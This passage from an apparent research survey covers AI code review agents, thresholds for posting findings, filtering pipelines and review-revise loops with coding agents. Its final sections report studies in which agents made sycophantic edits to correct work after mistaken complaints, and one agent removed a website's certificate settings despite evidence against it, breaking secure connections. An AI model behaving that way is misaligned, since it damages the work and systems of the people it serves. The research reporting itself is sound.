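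In the closest measurement from code review, by Sun and colleagues, pull request authors were more likely to address an AI comment when the pull request already contained more comment text. The researchers had also suggested that mass feedback from tools that run automatically might make developers less willing to respond. Both could be true, because a long discussion may mean that the author is already paying attention to the pull request. Researchers would have to vary the number of comments at random to separate its effect from that of the author's existing attention.

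### Where reviewers look after an automated review

Automated comments also affect human reviewers, who may read them before looking at the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and compared 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, the developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. In the third, they started from what they believed was a machine-written review, which listed every planted problem.

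| Result | Worked alone | Given ChatGPT's review | Given the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed at the start, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |

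Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems, but no more of the planted problems. ChatGPT had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added very few. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2 and the extra ones from ChatGPT averaged 1.6, so the longer reviews mostly gained minor problems.

The developers also concentrated on the lines that the supplied review mentioned. They kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 problems, so they added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. Some of this difference is harmless, because the developers given the review would have found a few of ChatGPT's problems themselves. But the narrower spread of lines suggests that they also searched less of the code. If a human reviewer of the refund pull request did the same, they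 might check the agent's five comments carefully and never ask what happens when the payment goes through but the record fails to save.

Neither kind of automated review made a statistically significant difference to the time developers spent. They still had to understand and check each comment, even when all the comments were right. This fits the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which people who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't.

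The experiment was small, and the programs had at most 528 lines. The reviewers did not know the code, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. A stronger agent would probably find more of the planted problems. The third condition imitated such an agent, but developers in that condition also commented on fewer lines between them than those who worked alone. The experiment did not vary the number of comments separately from their quality, so we can't conclude from it how many comments are too many.

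Comments can also help reviewers notice bugs they would otherwise miss. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing comments had this effect for particular kinds of bug. In another experiment, with 106 participants, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. These results suggest that reviewers have limited attention and that an early comment can influence where they direct it. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the automated comments. Their search is then independent of the comments, but the comments can no longer save them time.

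### Noise and abandoned pull requests

If poor comments drive people away, projects might also abandon more of the pull requests that only bots review. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked for this pattern in a collection of pull requests by coding agents. They compared pull requests that had comments only from bots with those that had comments only from people, leaving out any that a reviewer had approved, dismissed or asked the author to change.

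| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The researchers then examined the 98 bot-only pull requests that had closed without merging. They searched the comments for keywords about serious matters, such as crashes and security, or important ones, such as performance and maintainability, and called the share of comments with such content the signal ratio. The ratio was 30% or lower in 59 pull requests (60.2%), and the researchers concluded that noise contributed substantially to abandonment.

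The data do not support that conclusion, because the researchers did not score any merged pull requests. The 127 that merged after bot-only review might have had just as many noisy comments, and if so, noise would not explain why the others failed to merge. The difference in merge rates doesn't show that noise was the cause either, because a lack of interest in a pull request could explain both why no human commented on it and why it didn't merge.

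Keywords are also a poor way to recognise a useful comment. The exact comment on the refund pull request describes how the shop could lose money, but it mentions neither a crash nor a security flaw, so a keyword search could easily count it as noise. The scores for one bot suggest that this happened. GitHub's security scanner reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests, more than any other bot, and its average signal ratio was only 27.6%, even though security flaws counted as signal. Because the scanner was included, many of the results also do not concern general review agents.

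Chowdhury and colleagues also observed that the pull requests with the highest signal ratios had only one to three comments, and took this as a sign that good reviews are concise. But a pull request with a single comment can only score 0% or 100%. If every comment had a 30% chance of counting as signal, however many others there were, a pull request with one comment would get a perfect score 30% of the time, and one with three comments about 3% of the time. Short reviews would therefore dominate the top scores even if the number of comments had no effect on comment quality.

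## Deciding which findings to post

A review agent can usually find more possible problems than its readers have patience for, so its makers need a rule for which findings to post. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), OpenAI's account of the reviewer in its coding agent Codex, gives one. Under that rule, a comment is posted only if its expected benefit outweighs the expected effort of checking it and the expected harm of being wrong.

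### The break-even probability

The rule uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the finding is correct.
- S is the cost that a correct comment saves, such as the time a bug would have taken up later.
- V is the cost of checking the comment, which the author pays whether or not it is correct.
- F is the further harm of a false alarm, such as lost trust or a needless change to the code.

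Posting the finding pays when:

p × S > V + (1 − p) × F

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (S + F) > V + F. The break-even probability p*, above which posting pays, is therefore:

p* = (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a missed bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of harm. Posting the finding breaks even when its probability of being right is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%. Posting a finding that is probably wrong can therefore be worthwhile if the bug would waste a lot of time and the author can check the comment quickly.

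For a nitpick that saves 2 minutes and takes 5 to check, the formula gives 15 ÷ 12, or 125%, which is impossible for a probability. Even if the nitpick is certainly correct, the author loses 3 minutes overall by checking it. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The table applies the formula to some invented cases, in minutes.

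| Finding | S | V | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Same bug, with an example that exposes it | 60 | 1 | 10 | 16% |
| Same bug, described vaguely | 60 | 45 | 10 | 79% |
| Serious bug | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Spelling nitpick | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 88% |
| Nitpick that takes longer to check | 2 | 5 | 10 | never worth posting |

An agent can therefore make more of its findings worth posting by giving the author an easy way to confirm them, as the exact comment on the refund pull request does.

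Checking can take far longer than five minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described dismissing comments on code she knew well, then spending an hour on one and finding that Codex was right. If checking a comment takes an hour and catching the bug saves an hour, checking breaks even only if the comment is 100% likely to be right.

### Where the probability comes from

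A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) addresses the problem that language models don't naturally give calibrated scores, where answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. Across 14 models and three kinds of code revision, adjusting scores for small parts of an edit worked better than adjusting one score for the whole edit. Bond and Ketkar (2026), in *Building uReview*, report that the model in Uber's review agent, uReview, expresses complete confidence even when it is wrong.

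The share of correct findings also depends on how common bugs are. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models judge correct and buggy versions of short programs. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones. Both rates reflect Farrag's corrections to mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

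If those error rates stayed the same, the share of rejections that were justified would vary widely:

| Buggy programs per 100 | Justified rejections | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

In the last row, the agent's rejections fall below the 21% break-even even though the agent is no worse at judging code. A team with careful authors and good tests may therefore need a stricter reviewer than a team whose code often has bugs. Real pull requests are much longer than these programs, so the percentages won't apply directly to them.

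### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the author acts on every correct comment. If authors act on only half of them, the expected saving from the ordinary bug falls to 30 minutes and the break-even probability rises from 21% to 37.5%.

The formula also treats each comment separately, although a long review probably wears down the author's attention. Adding a term for attention, A, gives (V + F + A) ÷ (S + F). If A is 10 minutes, the break-even probability for the ordinary bug rises to 36%. A should probably grow with the number of comments already in the review, so that the tenth finding has to be stronger than the first.

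Whether a finding is worth posting also depends on the other findings. Once the exact comment is on the refund pull request, the vague one adds nothing because it reports the same bug. Mistakes also come in groups. An agent that doesn't know every order has a payment number could post the same false alarm on four lines, and four mistakes at once may damage trust more than four spread over a month.

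The rule is harder to apply to rare catastrophic bugs. For a bug that would waste 1,000 hours, the break-even probability is one in 4,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, and authors would stop reading long before the 4,000th warning. But an agent that drops every unlikely finding will also drop the few about bugs that could ruin the company. The average number of hours lost doesn't reflect this danger, because a company can absorb 1,000 hours lost to small bugs over a year more easily than a single failure of the same size.

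The rule is still useful for comparing findings. But its inputs are rough guesses, so a team that tunes a threshold to the nearest percentage point is assuming more precision than those guesses support.

### How OpenAI's reviewer performed

Trębacz and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and recall by varying the reviewer's instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. With broader instructions, the model found more real bugs but also reported more spurious ones. A newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, did better than GPT-5 on both measures, so a team can partly avoid the trade-off by using a better model.

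In a human evaluation on recent commits to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments when given only the diff, but also raised many false alarms. When it could open the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further. Crupi and colleagues got worse results with more context, but they chose the extra files in advance, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could search for relevant code itself.

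According to Trębacz, even the experienced engineers used in these evaluations found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain, so OpenAI also looked at what happened in use. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests generated entirely by Codex in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

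OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on code from its own underlying model, but the figures only weakly support that. The lower rate on Codex's code could mean that the comments were worse or that people supervising an agent are slower to act. Neither percentage accounts for bugs the reviewer missed, and a model that shares the coding agent's blind spots would miss some of the same bugs as the agent.

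In another test, the researchers gave the reviewer less and less computation to rediscover problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It still found many of them with little computation, but its recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people, which gives some reason for concern. Since the test contained only known problems, it could not measure whether the reviewer's new findings were correct.

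### CriticGPT as the earlier experiment

OpenAI had faced the same choice in 2024 with CriticGPT, which helps people grade ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on code from ChatGPT that contractors had edited to add subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They could also run a critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

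The contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each. They used seven-point scales to rate whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained a false alarm. They also rated its conciseness and overall quality. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well on it.

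Inserting the bugs gave the raters something definite to check. They agreed much more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about which critique was better overall. But the inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the errors ChatGPT made naturally.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but that fell to 63% for CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In a separate comparison of CriticGPT and ChatGPT as critics, the figure was also about 63%.

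One remedy for the extra nitpicks and false alarms in longer critiques was to have a person edit the critic's comments. Contractors could delete, edit or add to CriticGPT's comments, and they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques covered about as many problems as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms, though still more than critiques by people alone.

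Raters preferred critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT to those of unaided people in 60% of cases, which is no better than CriticGPT did alone. The contractors improved precision, but they had to spend time checking the comments, and a company with too few human reviewers can't easily spare that time.

### Choosing a critique by reward and length

McAleese and colleagues also built a search step that sets how many comments a critique contains. It counts comments by the passages of code that they quote, or highlight, and works as follows:

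1. It makes the critic start a highlighted passage and samples four possible continuations.
2. It scores them with the reward model and keeps the best two.
3. It makes the critic start another passage after each of those two, again with four continuations, and repeats this until it has completed four rounds.
4. It picks a winner from all 28 critiques written along the way (4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other three).

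The winner is the critique with the highest value of:

reward score + length weight × number of highlighted passages

The table shows how the weight changes the choice between three critiques with invented scores.

| Critique | Reward score | Passages | Total at weight 0 | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
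| Long | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

An extra passage is worth including if it lowers the reward score by less than the length weight. A higher weight therefore lets in weaker findings, as a lower break-even probability does. The search has one advantage over judging findings separately, which is that its reward model scores the whole critique and can penalize a comment that repeats another.

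The researchers tried four weights, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. They used the setting that averaged four for most results, but did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human feedback for each setting and train with it, which was too expensive.

### Checking findings with a second model

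A finding below the break-even probability may still be worth checking further. Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being correct, and would save or waste as much time as the ordinary bug. Posting it would lose 8 minutes on average. If software could first establish whether it was correct, without using the author's time, the team could post it only when it was right and gain an average of 5.5 minutes.

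Most published systems generate many findings, check them, merge duplicates and then drop or rank the rest. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. One model looks for violations of 219 review rules, and a second decides whether to keep each finding.

On 1,397 test cases, the second model raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. (The paper's text conflicts with its table of results, giving a rise in precision from 54.5% to 67.1%.) Of these cases, 767 contained a violation. Assuming each correct comment matched one violation, the filter removed an estimated 103 incorrect comments and 44 correct ones.

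About 30% of the dropped comments were therefore correct. For ordinary bugs with a break-even probability of 21%, the filter would have done more harm than good. For comments about naming or repeated code, where S is much smaller, dropping them was probably right. A team should judge a filter by the comments it removes as well as by the precision of those it keeps.

ByteDance also tested three ways for the filter to answer, using 400 further cases.

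| How the filter answers | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 63.3% | 77.5% | 1.7 |
| Reasons, then decision | 65.8% | 81.8% | 31.0 |
| Decision, then reasons | 77.1% | 69.0% | 1.7 |

The company chose the version that decides first because it had the highest precision and was fast. For a tool that runs overnight and looks for dangerous bugs, the slower version with higher recall might be better.

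A checking model can also fail to help, or even make the results worse. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested a pipeline from the video company Kuaishou on changes that had caused real losses. Its reviewing models score each finding from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how severe it is. The system drops any finding that scores 4 or less on either of the first two, sorts the rest by severity and keeps a fixed number. It then drops findings that only one reviewing model made, and a validator scores the remaining ones again.

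The table shows the validator's effect with four open models, all from 2024.

| Model | Known bugs found without validator | With validator | False-alarm rate without validator | With validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.1% | 20.0% | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| Mistral Large | 26.7% | 26.7% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 2.2% | 84.4% | 37.0% |

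With Mistral Large, validation removed some false alarms and lost no known bugs. With Qwen2, it lost a third of the bugs and barely reduced false alarms. The smaller Llama model appears to have had a low false-alarm rate mainly because it posted very little. Current models are far better, but a team still has to test the pair of models it plans to use.

Requiring two reviewing models to agree filters out random mistakes but not mistakes the models share. On the refund pull request, every model that can't see the database might raise the false alarm about an empty payment number. If only one model noticed that the shop could pay a refund and then fail to record it, the pipeline would drop that finding.

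### Checking findings by running code

Running the program gives evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for reviewers that propose a fix with each objection. The filter runs the original code and the fixed code on the same tests, including new ones that a model generates. It withdraws the objection if both versions pass and behave identically, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails.

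A test that refunds 80 dollars twice would give different results on the original code and the fix, so the exact comment on the refund pull request would be kept. For the false alarm, the original and the fix would behave identically on every order that the database allows. But if the test generator lacks the database rule, it might produce an order without a payment number, and the false alarm would be kept too.

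Farrag tried this filter on 195 objections to Python programs that the benchmark labelled correct. The filter removed 62 of them, and it also removed 11 objections to programs that were buggy. Many of the objections it kept were justified. In 82 cases the filter found an input on which the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different results, and in 57 of those the written requirement supported the fix.

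The models in Farrag's study rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and repair the code. In 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, asking for fixes would add about two false alarms and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. Using the time estimates for the ordinary bug, two false alarms waste 30 minutes, so asking for fixes saves time overall if each working fix saves the author more than about three and a half minutes.

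Large systems are harder to run than short functions, but some companies run them to check findings. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports on tests that a model writes to expose bugs in risky changes before they reach users. Automatic checks, some using fixed rules and some using language models, cut the number of results that people had to examine by 70%. Engineers then only have to confirm whether a change in behaviour was intentional. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its own reviewer, also describes a step that checks findings against the code's actual behaviour.

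### Dropping whole categories

S is difficult to estimate for a single finding, but a company can learn which kinds of comment its developers value. Uber's system, described in *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), uses a second model to give each comment a confidence score. The minimum score varies with the programming language, the category of comment and which of three specialised reviewers wrote it. The system then merges similar comments and suppresses categories that developers have rated poorly, such as style, minor logging changes and small gains in speed.

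Developers marked as useful 75% of the comments they rated, and code authors addressed about 65% of all comments. Uber compares the 65% with 51% for human comments, but the human figure counts only comments that the author considered to be about a bug and then addressed. By 2026, Bond and Ketkar reported about 25,000 comments a week. Authors addressed 67% of these, and almost three quarters of those about the most severe problems.

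ByteDance also removes individual rules. It considers retiring a rule if its comments are usually correct but developers rarely change the lines it flags. One such comment flagged an unexplained number 100 in a program. The comment was correct under the coding standard, but the developer disliked it. Over 18 weeks of retraining and rule changes, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%.

Developers still disagreed about the remaining comments. In a survey of 137 users, 74.5% said the tool was valuable. Complaints about correct but unnecessary comments (12.4%) were slightly more common than complaints about incorrect ones (10.9%). A filter that only checks facts would not have removed the unnecessary comments.

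Retiring categories has the same weakness as learning from dismissals. A category can be worthless on average and still contain an occasional comment that matters, so the tool should be able to post a severe finding whatever its category.

### Merging, ranking and staying silent

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a pipeline that combines most of these steps. Up to seven specialised reviewers check each change for issues in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model then merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and findings that contradict the project's conventions. It checks uncertain findings against the source code.

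Cloudflare's prompt for each reviewer includes a list of what not to report. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these lists the most valuable part of its prompts. Without them, the reviewers produced a stream of speculative warnings.

Reviewers label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning on an otherwise clean change doesn't. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests) and produced 159,103 findings.

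Cloudflare presents its average of 1.2 findings per review as deliberately low. But the average per merge request is 3.3, because the system reviews each one 2.7 times on average. Some of those findings are repeats, since each new review lists old problems that the author hasn't fixed. In the company's breakdown by reviewer, about 55% of findings were suggestions, the least serious kind.

People overrode the system on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. This is reassuring about the reviews that block a merge, but we can learn little from it about the other comments, because nobody needs to override a suggestion. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct or how many led to a change.

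A fixed cap on comments is simpler than a coordinator, but a sensible cap depends on the size of the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines had findings, with an average of 7.5 findings. Only 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines had any, and the average was 0.5. A cap of three would suit the small changes but hide most of the findings on the large ones. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings incorrect, which probably understates the errors, as Tricorder's click rate did.

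The agent also needs to be able to post nothing. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) argues that systems built to generate comments tend to treat silence as a failure, when it is often the right choice. GitHub reports that Copilot leaves no feedback in 29% of its reviews.

Posting no comments is also risky, because people may take it as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz had already seen colleagues begin to rely on the reviewer in this way. An agent that drops uncertain findings should at least not tell the author that the change has no problems, since it may have found several possible ones that fell just short of the threshold for posting.

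### When recall matters more

All of the companies above put precision first for comments that interrupt a busy author. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to keep developers' trust, and ByteDance and Uber made the same choice after developers began to ignore noisy comments. This makes sense when a human colleague will also read the code and tests will catch some of what the agent leaves out.

In security work, a missed flaw can do far more harm than a wasted hour, and specialists expect to follow false leads. The Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) describes many agents searching the same software for flaws. The foundation judges the search by how many candidate flaws turn out to be real. It warns that an agent's neat write-up and working demonstration make a candidate easy to trust, so people still have to check that the demonstration proves what the agent claims.

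Cloudflare recommends a similar arrangement when specialists are searching for security flaws. The stage that looks for flaws can use a low threshold and favour recall, because a separate validator does the first round of checking. The validator can't report flaws of its own. In ordinary code review, where authors are trying to finish their work, Cloudflare uses a high threshold and tells its security reviewer to leave out theoretical risks.

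Code that no person reads also justifies a lower threshold. Suppose missing a bug would waste 120 minutes, and a human reviewer would catch it half the time. The agent's comment saves an average of 60 minutes, so the break-even probability is 21%, as before. If nobody else reads the code, the comment saves the full 120 minutes and the break-even falls to about 12%. V and F also change when a coding agent reads the comments instead of a person.

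The third case is training, where a company can use a reviewer to score a coding model's attempts. There is no author to annoy, and each check takes very few resources. If S is 10, V is 0.1 and F is 1, all in the same units, the break-even probability is 10%. Trębacz and colleagues accept an oversensitive checker for this use because they want it to catch as many mistakes as possible.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, people who saw the critique found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave such answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Most of the critiques did not reveal a serious problem, but the rest led people to bad training data they would otherwise have missed.

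Scattered false alarms do little harm in training, but if the checker always flags the same harmless pattern, the coding model will learn to avoid that pattern. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates the people who review it.

A reviewer built for people would need more than a lower threshold to become a good training checker. During training, the checker can have extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions exactly, whereas a reviewer on a real pull request often has to guess what the author wanted. A checker accustomed to complete instructions would rightly object to the missing refund email whenever the task had asked for one. On the refund pull request, the same behavior produces the email remark.

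## When an AI agent reads the comments

Much of the argument for posting few comments is that human attention is limited. A coding agent does not get tired or annoyed, so it can deal with nitpicks that would waste a person's time. But it may also act on a wrong or irrelevant comment that a person would have dismissed.

### How the cost of a comment changes

In the rule for deciding which findings to post, V is the time or money spent checking a comment and F is the further harm of a false alarm. Both change when the reader is an agent. For the ordinary bug, which would waste 60 minutes, the break-even probability is 21% with a human author. If running an agent to check the comment costs the same as half a minute of someone's time, and F stays at 10 minutes, the break-even probability falls to 10.5 ÷ 70, or 15%.

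If the agent carries out every comment without checking, a false alarm leads to a wrong change that someone has to find and undo. With F at 60 minutes, the break-even probability rises to 60.5 ÷ 120, or about 50%. A reviewer should therefore post fewer uncertain findings to such an agent than to one that checks them first.

A review also uses an agent's tokens and running time, and a long one takes up space in the limited text a model can process at once. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 44 real programming tasks that Claude attempted and then reviewed. The ordinary review averaged about ten minutes and 46,000 output tokens, and the number of solved tasks fell from 33 to 32.

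### The generate-review-revise loop

Alenezi describes SWE-Review, a benchmark that scores a reviewer by how many tasks a coding agent solves after revising its work. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also passes comments to a coding agent and tests the result. A convincing comment that leads to no repair doesn't raise the score on this kind of measure.

The loop designed by Xie and colleagues works as follows:

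1. A coding model writes a first version from the task description.
2. A critic reads the task and the code, then returns an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the coding model revises the code, and the critic examines the new version.
5. The loop also stops after a set number of rounds, which was five in the longest runs.

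Another round helps only if it repairs more code than it breaks. Let s be the share of programs that are correct before the round, f the share of incorrect programs that it repairs, and b the share of correct programs that it breaks. The share that is correct afterwards is:

s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × f

Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with f at 30% and b at 10%. With those values, a coding model that starts at 10% correct rises to 36% after one round, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. For review to help a better coding model, the reviewer must break correct code less often.

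Their experiments with models from 2024 fit this pattern. The table shows how many problems the coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved with different critics.

| Critic | Hard problems, one round | Hard problems, five rounds | Easy problems, one round | Easy problems, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 8.4% | 9.2% | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 74.6% |
| Specially trained critic | 11.8% | 16.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

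Without a critic, the model solved 7.9% of the hard problems and 77.8% of the easy ones. After five rounds with either untrained critic, it solved fewer of the easy problems than it did without review.

Current models still have this problem. Farrag tested the fixes that models proposed when they rejected short programs. For buggy programs, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests, but 17.5% of the fixes for correct programs failed the tests or did not run. If a coding agent applied every fix without checking it, at the error rates Farrag measured, it would repair about nine programs and break about one among 100 programs of which 10 were buggy. If only one of the 100 were buggy, it would repair about one and break about one.

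A larger trial in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* added a review with written guidance to 500 tasks. Solved tasks rose from 407 to 413, with eight gained and two lost. The review also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed the tests both before and after it. Those changes may have improved the code in ways the tests did not measure, but somebody still has to read them.

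### When the loop stops

The stopping rule relies on the reviewer's verdict, which can contradict the reviewer's comments. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 plausible but wrong patches to Django, a web framework. In an exploratory analysis, many of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch had described its defect. A loop that uses only the verdict would stop at such a review and lose a useful comment. It would be safer to pass any reported functional defect to the agent, whatever the verdict.

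An overly strict reviewer causes the opposite problem. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly replaced its code reviewer with a better one. All but the last reviewer accepted nearly every patch, including failing ones. The last could tell good patches from bad, but it accepted only 47% of those that passed the tests, so in a loop with an agent it would send more than half of the finished work back for revision.

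### The refund comments in the loop

Suppose a coding agent wrote the refund pull request and receives the review agent's five comments. The coding agent can read the shop's code and database rules, but neither mentions the payment company's email.

| Comment | If the agent simply obeys | If the agent checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comment | Fixes the excess refund | Fixes it and tests two 80-dollar refunds |
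| Vague comment | Adds checks, perhaps the wrong ones | Looks for the bug itself or asks for an example |
| False alarm | Adds a check that is never needed | Finds the database rule and leaves the code alone |
| Email remark | Sends customers a second email | Cannot settle the question and asks a person |
| Spelling nitpick | Corrects the word | Corrects the word |

The spelling nitpick was barely worth a person's time, but an agent can fix it with almost no effort. The email remark becomes much more harmful, because a human author would have dismissed it in a minute, while an agent that followed it would cause every customer to get two emails.

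After this round, the reviewer may see that the agent has dealt with all five comments and approve the change. The code would still send the money on line 17 before saving the record on line 19. More rounds will not help unless the reviewer notices the problem or someone tests what happens when saving fails.

### How agents respond to mistaken comments

Agents often edit working code when someone tells them it is wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Gemini models with simulated users. In coding sessions, the agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of the edits were harmless, and Bui reports that agents broke working features after 0% to 11% of the complaints.

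Bui also tested reports and calculations. Five models each received mistaken complaints about 15 sound drafts and valid complaints about five flawed ones. They spoiled 41 of the 75 sound drafts (55%) and fixed 24 of the 25 flawed ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash spoiled all 15 of its sound drafts, while Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled none.

Bui's remedy is to have the agent record its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it reads the complaint. If the complaint is vague and the claim is well supported, the agent keeps its work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and revises only if it finds an error. With this method, the models spoiled nine sound drafts and still fixed 23 flawed ones. When they wrote the same record after reading the complaint, they spoiled 34 sound drafts.

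Simply telling an agent to stand firm worked less well. In unfinished coding work, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports when told to stand firm. The mistaken complaints Bui tested were mostly brief objections without a failing case, so a detailed but wrong review comment might be harder to resist.

An agent can't check some comments from the code. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent did correct work and then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent's files contained reasons to keep the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in systems it could not reach. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

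Agents sometimes found the right evidence and still caused the damage. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement for its security certificate, then removed the certificate's settings anyway, which cut off secure connections to the site.

Mao and colleagues then added a rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Across two models, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. All the accusations were false, so the test could not measure how often the rule would block a justified repair. The email remark raises a similar problem because the evidence against it is outside the repository. Most review comments are easier to check, so these damage rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary code review.

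### Detail and location

Coding models benefit from an explanation of what went wrong even when they already have the test results, because a failing test shows that the code is wrong but leaves the model to work out why. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 9.0% of the hard problems after receiving raw test results, and 11.8% when it first used those results to write a critique.

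In an example from *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program had to count the three-digit even numbers that a set of digits could form, but it wrongly allowed numbers such as 022. One critic was given a failing case and wrote a long, general critique that did not isolate the mistake. SCOPE's critic lists the requirements and compares the code with each, and it identified the violated requirement that the first digit cannot be zero. The coding model then had to make only a small fix.

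On 148 harder tasks, SCOPE's critic helped the coding model solve 19 that it had failed alone, compared with 16 for the other critic. Successful repairs changed a median of 28 lines with SCOPE's critic and 35 with the other. The two critics were different models, so the format of SCOPE's comments may not account for the whole difference.

Lamberti's experiments are more direct evidence that a precise location helps. Quoting the relevant code usually helped smaller models make correct edits. Better wording may help too. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a small coding model came closer to the intended change when it received rewritten versions of human review comments, but the researchers measured similarity to that change and did not run the code.

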